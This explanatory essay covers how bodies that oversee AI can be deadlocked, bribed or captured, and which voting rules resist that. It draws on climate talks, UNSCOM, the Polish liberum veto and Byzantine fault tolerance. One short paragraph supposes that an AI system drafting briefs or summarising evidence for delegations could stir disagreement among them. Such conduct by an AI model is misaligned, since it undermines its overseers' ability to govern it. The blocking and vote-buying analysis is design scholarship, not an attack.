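# How AI oversight bodies with many principals can be deliberately gridlocked or split, and which designs resist it

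## What are AI oversight bodies with many principals, and what counts as an attack on one?

An AI oversight body is a board, institute, forum or inspectorate whose job is to watch or limit the development or use of artificial intelligence. Many of these bodies, existing and proposed, answer to several parties at once, such as a charitable foundation and a group of investors, ten governments, or every state that signs a treaty. They can act only when enough of those parties agree. Opponents can therefore block such a body by keeping its members from reaching a decision, which is often easier than defeating it in open argument. Most of the evidence about this tactic comes from climate talks, weapons inspections and public health, where diplomats encountered it long before anyone proposed inspecting data centres.

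Company boards are the oversight bodies closest to the technology. OpenAI's board has to serve a non-profit mission and also satisfy investors. In November 2023, it dismissed the company's chief executive and reversed the decision within days.

Governments have set up institutes that test advanced models. Ten of these, from nine countries and the European Union, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was formed in 2024 under a name that included the word "safety". Each institute answers to its own government. The members met in Seoul in 2026 as they completed their first joint guidance, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The guidance advises outside evaluators on matters such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable.

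An international inspectorate for AI has been proposed but not created. It would run a verification regime, meaning the rules, inspectors and instruments that check whether parties keep an agreement. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. The UN weapons inspections in Iraq are a better guide to the politics of running such an inspectorate than anything in AI so far.

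### Why several principals are harder to serve than one

An oversight body is the agent of its principals, the people, states or organisations on whose behalf it acts and to which it answers. Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, adds that the grant of authority must be conditional; a principal that cannot take the authority back has abdicated.

Even a single principal has to deal with an agent that may have aims of its own and whose actions it cannot fully observe. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) models what happens when several principals with different wishes try to steer the same agent without coordinating. Each principal promises payments that depend on the outcome, and the agent picks the action that suits it best given the total. Each principal can therefore offset the others' incentives and add its own. Suppose one government promises a testing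 institute $10 million a year so long as risky models stay off the market, and another, whose companies build those models, promises $12 million a year so long as they go on sale. The institute then has a net offer of $2 million a year for letting them through.

Let *q* be the principals' combined gains under each possible outcome, *y* their combined payments, π the probabilities of the outcomes that the agent's action produces, and *J* the number of principals. Principals acting as one would choose π and *y* to maximise π·(*q* − *y*), within the limits of what the agent will accept. Uncoordinated principals settle at some π₀ and *y*₀ that maximise π·(*q* + (*J* − 1)*y*₀ − *Jy*). The two expressions are the same when *J* is one, but when *J* is larger, each principal treats the others' payments as money it can redirect. The group can then settle on an action that a united group would have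 rejected.

The principals' combined payments secure whatever action the agent takes at the lowest possible cost, so any inefficiency comes from the choice of action, not from duplicate incentives. Uncoordinated principals do as well as possible only where a united group could have got the ideal action at the ideal price, meaning that the agent's hidden conduct cost them nothing. Where hidden conduct does cost them something, rivalry between the principals generally adds a further loss. AI oversight probably falls into this second category, since a minister can read an evaluator's report but can hardly judge how hard the evaluator looked.

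The agent in this model only adds up offers and chooses. Principals can pull a real official in different directions, but the official can also play them off against each other. An official with two principals can follow whichever instruction he or she prefers and use the other principal's demands as an excuse, or show each principal the other's complaints as proof of balance.

It matters whether the principals give their orders separately or together. Bernheim and Whinston treat the shareholders of a public company as a single principal even when they disagree about its aims, because company procedure guarantees one collective decision on managers' pay. Tierney calls such a group a collective principal and contrasts it with the European Commission's principals, the Council of Ministers and the European Parliament, which hold separate authority over it. No member of a collective principal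 can hire, fire or instruct the agent alone, and if the members cannot agree, the status quo stands. Strictly speaking, the principal is the group as a whole, though each member is commonly called a principal too.

That last rule can protect an agent. In 1991 the UN Security Council created UNSCOM, a commission to check that Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM set up its own intelligence-analysis unit even though the United States objected, and in 1995 it set up a unit to uncover concealment even though Russia objected. In 1998 Russia and France complained that the inspectors were too aggressive, but the inspectors carried on. New orders would have needed nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members, who no longer agreed about Iraq.

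Tierney deliberately concentrates on formal rules, and concedes that his kind of model will predict badly where officials respond to bribes or outside pressure instead. The focus on formal rules also leaves out a subtler influence: a member that cannot issue an order can still control how much it gives the agent of what the agent needs. UNSCOM, for example, relied on intelligence from member states, usually the United States and Britain. A collective principal may so come to behave like several separate ones.

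*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) distinguishes the authority that states delegate to an international agent from the authority they pool in a body that decides collectively. When states pool authority, they have to choose between keeping and giving up a national veto. An opponent of an inspectorate can therefore attack either the inspectors, who hold delegated authority, or the council above them, which holds pooled authority and is often the easier target.

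### The decisions a body cannot do without

The body's coordination machinery is the set of rules and routines its members use to reach joint decisions. It has to produce at least eight kinds of decision, each with a default outcome, which is what happens if the body decides nothing. The defaults below are the usual ones, but a charter can set others.

| Joint decision | What the members have to settle | Usual default outcome |
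|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Which subjects they may discuss | The subject stays off the table |
| Rules of procedure | How votes and objections work | Provisional rules or habit prevail |
| Appointments | Who chairs, directs and inspects | Posts stay empty, or incumbents stay on |
| Budget | How much money, and for which work | Work shrinks or stops |
| Access | Which sites, systems and records inspectors may see | Inspectors see what the host chooses to show |
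| Findings | What the body will state as fact | Each member keeps its own version |
| Enforcement | What follows from a breach | Nothing follows |
| Renewal | Whether the mandate continues past its end date | The mandate lapses |

None of these looks dramatic, which is part of their appeal to a blocker. *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (De Pryck, Viola and colleagues, 2025) describes governments fighting over single words in the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific assessment body. For example, an "appreciable" human influence on the climate became a "discernible" one. The paper also cites a count showing that a delegate from an OPEC oil exporter chaired the G77, the main bloc of developing countries, in six of the eleven years from 1994 to 2004.

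Whether a deadlock hurts the body or its opponents depends on what happens when no decision is made. UNSCOM could withstand its critics because its 1991 mandate stayed in force until the Security Council changed it. If the mandate had needed a new vote every year, the same disagreement among the five permanent members could have ended it. UNSCOM could monitor Iraq, but enforcement through sanctions remained with the Council, where any permanent member could block a change.

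Sustained blocking can leave a body gridlocked, split, or with an emptied mandate. A gridlocked body still exists but cannot take the decisions it was set up to take. The UN climate talks, for example, have made virtually no progress in thirty years on emissions from international aviation and shipping. In a split, the members break into camps that no longer act together, or that set up rival bodies. An emptied mandate is harder to spot from outside, because the body still meets, publishes and renews its budget even though its decisions no longer affect the problem it was created to deal with. De Pryck and colleagues see something close to this in how the climate talks have treated adaptation to a changed climate. In 2005 the parties set up a work programme on adaptation, which looked like an advance at the time but in retrospect committed them mostly to years of further discussion.

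### Who might attack

A member has better access to an oversight body than any outsider. It can speak in meetings and, where decisions need consensus (they pass only if no member formally objects), it can come close to blocking a decision alone. *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (Depledge, De Pryck and Roberts, 2023) traces how Saudi Arabia joined the UN climate talks and then slowed them over three decades. It did so because oil and gas bring in half of its national income and 70 percent of its export earnings, and its government has regarded ambitious climate policy as a bigger threat than climate change.

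States outside the deciding group have to work through those inside it. Iraq complained about UNSCOM for years and occasionally persuaded individual Council members to press the inspectors to defer more to Iraqi sovereignty. It helped that some of those members wanted the sanctions on Iraq lifted. Tierney recounts that France and China had commercial reasons, and that Russia could not collect billions that Iraq owed it while the sanctions lasted.

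Regulated companies are the best-documented attackers because of evidence from the tobacco industry. A committee of outside experts reviewed internal tobacco company documents for the World Health Organization's *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000). It found that the companies had tried to cut the organisation's tobacco budgets, set other UN agencies against it, and persuade developing countries that tobacco control was a rich-country agenda. They rarely argued the health question on its merits. Much of the work went through ostensibly independent institutes and experts with undisclosed industry funding. The committee thought it reasonable to believe that this caused significant harm, though it could not quantify it. One of its 58 recommendations, listed as key in the World Health Organization's *Tobacco control* (2001), was to formally vet prospective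 experts and advisers for conflicts of interest, which any AI body could also do.

An AI system could conceivably be an attacker too. One that drafts papers for delegations or summarises evidence for inspectors would have opportunities to create disagreement, if it had some reason to. This is conjecture for now, whereas there are historical precedents for the other three kinds of attacker.

### Telling an attack from an honest objection

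An attack on an oversight body is a deliberate effort to stop its members from deciding together. Voting against a measure because it is bad is not an attack, and neither is using a veto to protect an interest that the veto exists to protect. De Pryck and colleagues define climate obstruction more loosely, as efforts by powerful interests to slow or block action, and caution that deliberate obstruction is only one explanation for the lack of progress.

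Nobody can observe a delegation's motives directly, so a working test has to rely on conduct. The questions are whether the objector would accept any text, whether its reasons change as others address them, and whether it gains if the body decides nothing.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, holds that negotiations are not meaningful when a party "insists upon its own position without contemplating modification of it", a standard set out in the UN Watercourses Convention's *Negotiating watercourse agreements in good faith*. Some of the Saudi record looks bad by that standard. Observers described heads of delegation who blocked whole texts, or large parts of them, without giving a reason, and negotiators who sometimes left the room afterwards. But a state that has promised to negotiate is not obliged to agree. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Salam*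 quotes the jurist Michel Virally as saying that such a state keeps the right to prevent a settlement, provided it acts in good faith. Rejecting several drafts is therefore little proof of bad faith, and the test is whether the objector can name a draft it would sign.

Judges examined a state's shifting reasons for an objection in the International Court of Justice case *Application of Interim Accord* (2011). Greece had promised in a 1995 accord not to object if its northern neighbour, now North Macedonia, sought to join NATO, but it objected in 2008. Greece defended the objection partly as a response to the neighbour's own breaches of the accord. The judges compared dates and found that some of the alleged breaches concerned events after the NATO summit, so they could not have prompted the objection. The court found only one breach proven, an army regiment's use of a banned symbol in 2004.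 That use had stopped the same year, and Greece could not connect it with its objection in 2008. The court held by fifteen votes to one that Greece had broken its promise.

The case shows how to detect a justification that was offered late, but doing so reveals little about motive. Greece's main grievance, its neighbour's name, was public, long-standing and by all appearances sincere. The judges could also compare the objection with a written promise, and most oversight bodies will have no such promise to use. The proceedings took three years.

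Of the three signs, gain from delay is the easiest to establish but the weakest on its own. An oil exporter earns more the longer climate talks last. But anyone who sincerely thinks a proposed rule is harmful also gains when it fails. China's insistence that rich countries cut emissions first is convenient for China, yet De Pryck and colleagues cite research that traces it partly to strongly held moral views.

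The signs are stronger evidence when they appear together and over time. *Striving for No* (Depledge, 2008) reserves the term "systematic obstructionism" for the sustained and aggressive use of such tactics against the general thrust of a negotiation, rather than one or two issues within it. The researcher Morten Flisnes later counted 45 Saudi acts of obstruction in open climate meetings between 2012 and 2018. Such a count is better evidence than any single walkout, although it gives a tedious speech the same weight as a blocked decision and leaves out everything that happened in closed meetings.

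Even so, the test will wrongly label some parties as obstructive. States that are stalling raise the same objections as small delegations that really cannot attend two meetings at once or work from untranslated documents. Depledge and colleagues are confident that long-time observers can tell the difference. Perhaps they can, but observers have agendas too. The Climate Action Network, a coalition of campaign groups, gives a mocking "Fossil of the Day" award for obstruction and tends to choose countries it thinks it can embarrass. The European Union got one in 2023, despite a record that De Pryck and colleagues call consistently proactive.

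Deliberate obstructors can also escape detection. Other governments benefit from Saudi objections without having to speak, and the Saudi delegation itself tends to stay quiet when a dispute between the United States and China is already blocking progress. The tobacco companies would have escaped detection easily because they were not present at the negotiations. Their intentions became public only because lawsuits in the United States forced the release of millions of pages of confidential documents.

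A body can improve its chances by requiring every objector to state its reasons in writing when it objects. Judges or fellow members can then compare later reasons with the original ones, as the court did with Greece's. This rule doesn't stop a company from working through someone else's delegation, so it has to be paired with vetting of advisers.

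## How much blocking power does each voting rule give away?

Written reasons and vetted advisers make obstruction easier to spot, but a member that can block a decision alone may not care about being noticed. The voting rule determines how many members an opponent must win over to block a decision. Requiring more votes protects members better against decisions they dislike, but also makes good decisions easier to sabotage.

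### The cost of agreeing and the cost of losing

The economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, imagined someone choosing a voting rule for a group without knowing who will later be on the winning side. This person weighs two costs. The external cost is the harm they expect from decisions that others make. It is greatest when any one member can act for the group, falls as more members have to agree, and reaches zero under unanimity, since nobody consents to a loss. The decision cost is the time and effort needed to reach agreement. It rises as more members have to agree, and very steeply as their number approaches the whole group. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

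In an invented example, a ten-member body has an external cost of 40 if decisions need six votes, and this cost falls by 10 with each further vote required, to zero at ten. The decision costs of requiring six, seven, eight, nine and ten votes are 16, 20, 27, 40 and 80. The two costs add up to 56, 50, 47, 50 and 80, so the eight-vote rule has the lowest total.

The steep rise near unanimity comes from bargaining. When a group needs only some of its members, it can turn away anyone who asks too much. Under unanimity it needs everyone's consent, so each member can try to demand the whole gain from the agreement in return. Buchanan and Tullock thought that stubborn and apparently unreasonable members would do best. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the same book, gives the example of towns where any 20 percent of nearby property owners can stop an exception to the zoning rules.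 Getting consent from 80 percent of owners is much easier than getting it from all of them, because even a stubborn owner will hesitate to refuse compensation when too few neighbours might join a protest.

That argument works for members who are holding out for a better share. It helps much less against a member who wants no decision at all, because no share would win them over. Such a member raises decision costs. If those costs double in the example, the totals become 72, 70, 74, 90 and 160, and the rule with the lowest total changes from eight votes to seven. A body that expects deliberate obstruction should therefore want a somewhat lower threshold than one that expects only hard bargaining.

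Buchanan and Tullock recommended different voting rules for different kinds of decision. They expected anyone whose established rights a group could take away to insist on near-unanimity, or to prefer no joint action at all. A government that has to open its data centres to foreign inspectors would probably reason the same way. They also thought that when a group's members differ sharply, near-unanimity requires too much bargaining, but the members fear each other too much to accept anything less. They advised such groups to decide fewer things together. An AI inspectorate that included both the United States and China would surely be such a group, which is a reason to keep its mandate narrow.

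### What each added veto removes

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, starts from the changes a group could accept rather than from its costs. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Each veto player accepts some alternatives to the status quo, and only those that all of them accept can pass.

Suppose an inspectorate makes two unannounced inspections a year, and each veto player prefers whichever number is closer to its own ideal. A player whose ideal is eight will accept any change to between three and thirteen inspections. One whose ideal is six will accept three to nine, so the two could agree on any number in that range. A third player whose ideal is seven would accept three to eleven, and so rules out none of those options. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". A fourth whose ideal is three will accept only three,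 and if a fifth is content with two, all five cannot agree on any change.

Adding a veto can never widen the range of changes a body can pass, because each change must satisfy one more member as well as all the existing veto holders. Whether it narrows the range depends on the new holder's preferences. Twenty like-minded governments with vetoes may leave more room for change than three rivals would. An opponent trying to gridlock the body therefore gains more from one outlier with a veto than from any number of moderate sympathisers.

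The range of acceptable proposals also limits what the drafter of a proposal can get passed. If the members would accept anything from three to nine inspections over the status quo, a chair who prefers eight can get eight, and one who prefers four can get four. If a single veto narrows the range to three, the choice of chair makes little difference.

Tsebelis's best example of the process in reverse is the European Union. Under an informal agreement, its Council of Ministers normally required unanimity until 1987, when the Single European Act brought in qualified majorities, which require a set share of votes above one half. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The new rule probably explains much of this, but not all, because the governments that agreed to it also wanted the market.

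### Counting the blockers

If a body has *n* members and a measure needs *q* votes, the smallest group that can block the measure by withholding its votes has *n* − *q* + 1 members. This blocking minority is four under a rule of seven votes out of ten, and one under unanimity. It is seven in the UN Security Council, which requires nine votes out of fifteen, leaving aside the permanent members' vetoes.

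Suppose that on a given decision each member has a 5 percent chance of being willing to block, independently of the others. Under unanimity or consensus, one willing member is enough, so the chance of a block with *n* members is 1 − 0.95^*n*. That is about 40 percent with 10 members, 64 percent with 20 and 99.9 percent with 128. No member has to be especially difficult, which makes the fate of the old Polish parliament, where a single deputy could end a session, less surprising. Under the seven-of-ten rule, a block requires four willing members, and the chance of that is about 0.1 percent.

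A body also has to make more than one decision. If a ten-member body needed eight separate decisions to function, one for each kind in the earlier table, its chance of getting all eight without a block would be under 2 percent with unanimity and about 99 percent with a seven-vote rule. These figures hold only if the members willing to block vary at random from one decision to the next. A real blocker is likely to remain one, so the unanimity estimate is too low for a body whose members all want it to work and too high for a body with one member determined to block it.

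A qualified majority protects a body only to the extent that its members decide independently, and that is the weaker assumption. Military allies and customers of the same gas supplier tend to change their minds together, and an opponent can sway them all with one threat or offer. If four of the ten members form a bloc that always votes together, still with a 5 percent chance of being willing to block, the bloc is a blocking minority by itself under the seven-vote rule, and the chance of a block rises from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent. A bloc of three needs one more willing member, which puts the chance at about 1.5 percent. Under unanimity, however, a bloc of four lowers the chance from 40 to 30 percent, because the body then has seven separate decision-makers instead of ten.

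Hostile members can make proposals easier to block even when they are too few to block them alone. Tsebelis considers a parliament of six equal parties, one of which votes against everything. A proposal that needs the support of four parties must then win four of the remaining five. In a ten-member body with a seven-vote rule, three permanent opponents mean that the other seven members must all agree, so each of them has, in effect, a veto.

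Staying away can have the same effect. Some decisions of the European Parliament need the votes of more than half of all members, including those absent. If a share *a* of the members is absent, the share needed among those present is ½ ÷ (1 − *a*). That is two thirds when a quarter of the members are absent, three quarters when a third are, and everyone present when half are. The Parliament's leaders responded by concentrating votes on Wednesdays.

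Counting only the votes of those present removes this weakness but can let a minority overturn the status quo when others are absent. In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) studied online votes in which some voters are fake and some genuine ones don't vote. In one example, three genuine voters all want to keep the status quo, but two don't vote, so two fake voters outvote the third. The remedy is to add fictitious votes for the status quo. Two are enough here, since the fake voters then have only two of the five votes. Meir and colleagues proved that no other rule does better when any genuine voter might be absent.

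A designer would like a voting rule to have both safety and liveness. Safety means that hostile voters cannot change the status quo against the wishes of the genuine ones, and liveness means that the genuine voters can still change it. Higher thresholds improve safety but reduce liveness. If a change needs more than 90 percent of the votes, for example, two hostile voters can block eighteen genuine ones, and passing the change takes a nineteenth.

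### The price of a block

An outsider with no vote can try to buy votes. *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, a theoretical computer science paper, treats bribes simply as payments, without moral judgement of those who take them. That usage also suits diplomacy, where the payment may be a cheap loan or a trade concession.

If a measure needs *q* of *n* votes to pass, the price of blocking it is the combined price of the cheapest *n* − *q* + 1 members. Under unanimity, that is the price of the single cheapest member. The table below assumes ten members who sell their votes for $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $10 million. The last column gives the price of capture, which means buying enough votes to pass a measure that every other member opposes.

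| Votes needed, out of 10 | Blocking minority | Chance of a block, at 5 percent per member | Price of a block | Price of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 0.006% | $15 million | $21 million |
| 7 | 4 | 0.1% | $10 million | $28 million |
| 8 | 3 | 1.2% | $6 million | $36 million |
| 9 | 2 | 8.6% | $3 million | $45 million |
| 10 | 1 | 40% | $1 million | $55 million |

Unanimity also gives blockers a bargaining advantage that the table doesn't show. To pass a measure, a buyer has to bargain with every holdout, and each can raise its price. A buyer who wants to block the measure needs only one of the ten members and can make them compete on price.

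An outsider may not even need to pay these prices. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can control a committee's decisions at no cost if it can reward decisive votes differently from other votes. Suppose a company wants to defeat a measure under the seven-of-ten rule. It promises each member more than the measure is worth to them if their vote against it is decisive, and a very small sum for any other vote against. Voting against is then every member's best choice, whatever the others do. All ten vote against, so no single vote is decisive and the company owes each member only the very small sum.

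The contract works only if members believe the promise and care only about the result. A minister who has to defend the vote at home will want more than a small bribe. But even without such an elaborate contract, people sell their votes cheaply when they think those votes no longer matter. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* gives the example of jury tampering by the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa. According to a witness, he tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the others. The paper illustrates the effect with a model of three members who decide by majority, each privately losing something between 0 and 1 if a proposal passes. Buying just two of them for certain could cost 1 each, because each would know that their vote mattered. Buying all three costs only about 0.89 in total, because each member is less likely to be decisive and so accepts less.

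A secret ballot makes it harder for an outsider to reward votes, because the outsider cannot see them. But it conflicts with the rule that objectors should give their reasons in writing, which only works if everyone knows who objected. A body probably has to choose according to which threat it fears more. Open votes suit a council of governments, because delegates act on instructions and their governments want to see how they voted. Secret ballots make more sense for individual experts, whom a company could approach one by one.

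### How many hostile members a body can survive

Lowering the threshold makes blocking harder and capture easier. Suppose that *f* of the *n* members are hostile and act together, and for now that all the honest members agree. To prevent blocking, the honest members must be able to reach the threshold *q* without help, so *q* can be at most *n* − *f*. The threshold must also be at least *f* + 1, so that the hostile members cannot reach it by themselves and capture the body. Both conditions can hold only if *n* is at least 2*f* + 1. For example, three hostile members can neither block nor capture a body of seven that requires four votes.

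Cryptographers use the same arithmetic to protect secret keys. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) introduced a way to divide a key into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them rebuild it and fewer than *k* reveal nothing. If *n* is 2*k* − 1, the owner can lose *k* − 1 pieces and still recover the key, and a thief who gets *k* − 1 pieces learns nothing. Shamir wrote that in a group of mutually suspicious people, giving each member a veto can paralyse the group, whereas a well-chosen *k* lets a large majority act and a large minority block action. Proposals for AI chips that run only with the approval of *k* parties out of *n* use the same idea.

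A designer can choose *k* to guard against one of the two dangers more than the other. *Secret Sharing*, a textbook chapter, describes how any five of seven key-holders can rebuild the master key that secures the internet's address system. A thief with four pieces would get nothing, but losing three pieces would make the key unrecoverable by this route. A four-of-seven rule would withstand the theft or loss of three pieces, so the five-of-seven rule protects more against theft and less against accidents.

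A harder problem arises when hostile members can tell different camps different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) illustrates it with a group of generals, some of whom may be traitors, who communicate by messenger. In a group of one commander and two lieutenants, one lieutenant might hear "attack" from the commander, then hear from the other lieutenant that the commander said "retreat". The first lieutenant can't tell which of them is lying. Lamport and colleagues proved that with unsigned messages, loyal generals can be sure of acting together only if they make up more than two thirds of the total.

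The same thing can happen to a committee of nine that has three hostile members and needs six votes to pass a decision. Suppose the six honest members divide evenly between two drafts, and the hostile members privately promise each camp their support. Each camp then counts six votes, and the committee has passed two incompatible decisions. To prevent this, any two winning groups must share at least one honest member, who would not vote for both drafts. Two groups of *q* members drawn from *n* overlap by at least 2*q* − *n*, so with *f* hostile members, 2*q* − *n* must be at least *f* + 1. Since *q* can still be no more than *n* − *f*, *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1.

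If three of ten members are hostile and decisions require seven votes, the seven honest members have exactly the votes they need to act without the other three. Any two groups of seven share at least four members, so at least one shared member is honest and can refuse to approve two conflicting decisions.

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, derive the same limit by considering computers that don't reply. If up to *f* of a network's *n* computers may be faulty, the network must be able to proceed after *n* − *f* reply, because the other *f* may never do so. But those *f* may just be slow, and *f* of the computers that did reply could be faulty. That would leave as few as *n* − 2*f* honest replies, which must outnumber the *f* faulty ones, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*.

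An oversight body can avoid much of the double-dealing that makes agreement so difficult in computer networks. Lamport and colleagues found that unforgeable signed messages solve the Byzantine generals problem for any number of traitors, because a commander who signs two contradictory orders can be caught. A public roll call gives roughly the same protection, since every member sees the same votes. Members can still tell different colleagues different things in private consultations and in votes by correspondence.

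That brings the requirement back down to 2*f* + 1 only if capture means that the hostile members win without any honest votes. In the seven-member body, three hostile members need just one honest ally to pass something that the other three honest members oppose. A more sensible standard is that nothing should pass without the support of a majority of the honest members. In the worst case, *f* of the *q* votes in favour are hostile, so *q* − *f* must be more than half of *n* − *f*. Together with the limit on blocking, this again requires *n* to be greater than 3*f*, even if no member tells different members different things. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) reports a matching result for online votes, where genuine voters can stay both safe and able to act as long as no more than about a third of the electorate is fake. The one-third limit is therefore a reasonable guide for committees,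 although the usual reason for it often doesn't apply to them.

A more serious problem with the comparison to computers is that honest governments often disagree even when they have the same evidence. Majority voting among machines depends on working processors producing the same output from the same input, as Lamport and colleagues acknowledge. In the body of ten with three hostile members, the formula ensures that the seven honest members have enough votes to act without the other three. But all seven must agree, and the formula doesn't guarantee that they will.

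Castro and Liskov also assume that computers fail independently, and advise running different software under different administrators to make this more likely. Governments share allies, creditors and suppliers, and an opponent can recruit more of them over time, so nobody writing a charter can treat *f* as a known number. A body of seven designed for two hostile members has no margin if a third changes sides.

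A computer also carries out the decision it has helped to reach, whereas a government that loses a vote may ignore the result, withhold its money or leave. Buchanan and Tullock set this possibility aside by assuming that members generally have to stay in the group. For a treaty body, this risk may be the main argument against low thresholds. If seven members outvote the three that own most of the data centres, the seven still need the three's cooperation to inspect them.

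### Who gains when the members decide nothing

Engineers decide in advance how a system should treat a missing message. In the Byzantine generals problem, a lieutenant who receives no order retreats, because the procedure has to produce some action even if a treacherous commander sends nothing. The lieutenants must be able to tell that no order is coming, which in practice requires a deadline. Similarly, when a delegation is still "awaiting instructions" from its capital, the other members cannot treat its silence as an answer unless there is a deadline.

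A veto protects whoever prefers the default outcome, so, as Tsebelis remarks, people who like the status quo will like rules that make it hard to change. Buchanan and Tullock argue in *The Rule of Unanimity* that failing to remove a harm that joint action could have removed is a cost like any other. A member that blocks a safety rule may call itself cautious, but whether it is depends on what happens without the rule.

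In a ten-member body with a seven-vote rule, any four members can block a decision. If the charter requires companies to get the body's approval before releasing a powerful new model, four cautious members can stop a release, and a company's lobbyists have to win seven votes. If the charter instead lets companies release the model unless the body forbids it, four members friendly to the company can stop a ban, so the lobbyists have to win only four votes.

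Handing out vetoes can make sense when inaction is the safe choice. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) analyses procedures in which several agents act in turn, and requires that for every harmful outcome, at least *k* of them each had a chance to prevent it alone. If *k* + 1 agents have that power, *k* rogue agents working together cannot cause the harm unless at least one honest agent also fails to prevent it. The protection covers only outcomes that the designer has listed as harmful. If a stalled decision also does harm, for instance because a dangerous model stays on sale while the members argue, a veto that prevents one harm can cause the other.

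No single default suits all of a body's decisions. A hazardous release could require enough votes to approve it, while an inspector's access could continue unless enough members vote to end it. Reverse consensus is the strongest version of the second default, because a measure takes effect unless every member agrees to stop it. It also lets one member prevent the others from stopping a bad measure, so its safety depends heavily on who may propose measures.

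## How have a few members paralysed bodies that decide by consensus?

In the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a large eastern European state that its neighbours divided among themselves in the late eighteenth century, any deputy could block a measure alone. This rule was close to the opposite of reverse consensus. By the end of the seventeenth century, any deputy could also end the session and cancel every law already passed in that session.

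### The Polish veto

This power, the *liberum veto* (Latin for "free veto"), grew out of an older custom of unanimous consent. Each deputy in the parliament, or Sejm, represented a regional assembly of nobles and answered to it for the Sejm's decisions. Nobles counted as equals, so overruling even one region seemed to violate that equality. At first the custom did limited harm, because other deputies often persuaded or frightened an objector into backing down, and an objection that stood blocked only one law. In 1611, for example, objections defeated some resolutions while others passed.

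The veto became far more destructive in the middle of the century, when the Sejm began to treat all of a session's laws as a single whole. If a session had agreed on nineteen laws and one deputy objected to the twentieth, all twenty failed. An outsider who wanted the session to produce nothing could now use a deputy with any grievance, rather than having to find one who opposed a particular reform.

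Deputies also used the veto to end sessions. The Sejm of 1652 is popularly remembered as the first session broken by the veto, though Władysław Siciński had objected only to extending it past its legal time limit. Over the next few sessions, colleagues still overruled some vetoes. In 1669 Adam Olizar, a deputy from Kyiv, ended a session before it had finished its business, and the session of 1688 collapsed before electing a presiding officer.

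In the first half of the eighteenth century, Russia and Prussia paid Polish deputies to veto reforms that might have strengthened the country. Decisions had to be unanimous, so it was enough to find one deputy who would sell his veto cheaply. Some deputies took money from Polish magnates instead, and others opposed reform without a bribe because they thought the country was already living in a golden age.

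About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of them passed no legislation. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of those failures, about a fifth of all sessions, to the veto and the other 21 to other causes. Failures became more common over time. The veto wrecked half the sessions held under King John III Sobieski (1674–1696). Under Augustus II (1697–1733), only 8 of 18 sessions passed any laws, and between 1734 and 1763 just one did. Provincial assemblies and magnates ran the country in the meantime, so deadlock suited some powerful Poles as well as Poland's neighbours.

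The nobles could get around the veto by forming a confederation, a league with a declared political purpose that decided by majority vote. If the members of the Sejm declared themselves a confederation, they could meet as a "confederated Sejm", in which no single deputy could stop the proceedings. Reformers therefore didn't have to abolish the veto first, which any deputy could have blocked.

Reforms in 1764–1766 introduced majority voting in the Polish Sejm for most economic and tax matters and banned binding instructions from the regional assemblies. Conservatives with foreign backing fought to keep the veto for other matters, and the "Cardinal Laws" of 1768 protected it. A confederated Sejm, which decided by majority, abolished the veto in the constitution of 3 May 1791. Two years later another confederated Sejm, meeting at Grodno under Russian and Prussian duress, ratified the second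 partition of the country. The neighbouring powers had relied on the veto when they wanted to prevent decisions, but majority rule served them better when they needed the partition approved, because a single deputy could not block it.

The political scientist Dalibor Roháč argues that the veto restrained the monarchy and helped to make the rule of law, religious tolerance and limited government normal in Poland while religious hatred and despotism devastated other parts of Europe. Many historians consider it a major cause of the country's decline and destruction. Both judgements can be right, because a rule that protects a minority from its own king can become a liability once foreign kings start paying the minority. The veto can't fully explain Poland's fate, since its neighbours would have wanted its land under any voting rule.

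### The Conference on Disarmament

Some organisations can easily remove a veto because one person has the authority to abolish it. Until the early 1990s, any department head at IBM could delay a company-wide strategy, often for months, by formally declining to agree to it. A new chief executive, Louis Gerstner, abolished the practice. A body of sovereign states has nobody with that authority. The Conference on Disarmament, a permanent forum in Geneva for negotiating arms treaties, can change its consensus rule only by consensus.

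The Conference on Disarmament has 65 members, including every state with nuclear weapons. It needs consensus even to decide the length of its meetings, according to *Mandate and Working Methods in the Conference on Disarmament* (Cartagena, 2019), a history by a Spanish diplomat who served there. The last treaty it negotiated was the nuclear test ban of 1996, which India blocked until supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), by two officials of the UN's disarmament office, counts more than 25 years without substantive negotiations.

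A lack of treaties does not by itself prove gridlock. The Conference also concluded no treaties between 1979 and the chemical weapons ban of the early 1990s, but in those years it adopted its work plans on time and kept negotiating. Since then it has rarely started negotiations at all.

At the beginning of each year, members of the Conference on Disarmament have to agree on an agenda and a programme of work. The agenda is easy to agree on because it is broad enough to cover almost anything. The 2026 agenda, for example, begins with the end of the nuclear arms race. The programme of work is harder to agree on, and negotiations can't begin without it. The rules require only that it include a schedule of activities. Until the mid-1990s it was little more than that, and the Conference sometimes did without one. In 1996 it revived the previous year's test-ban committee and carried on.

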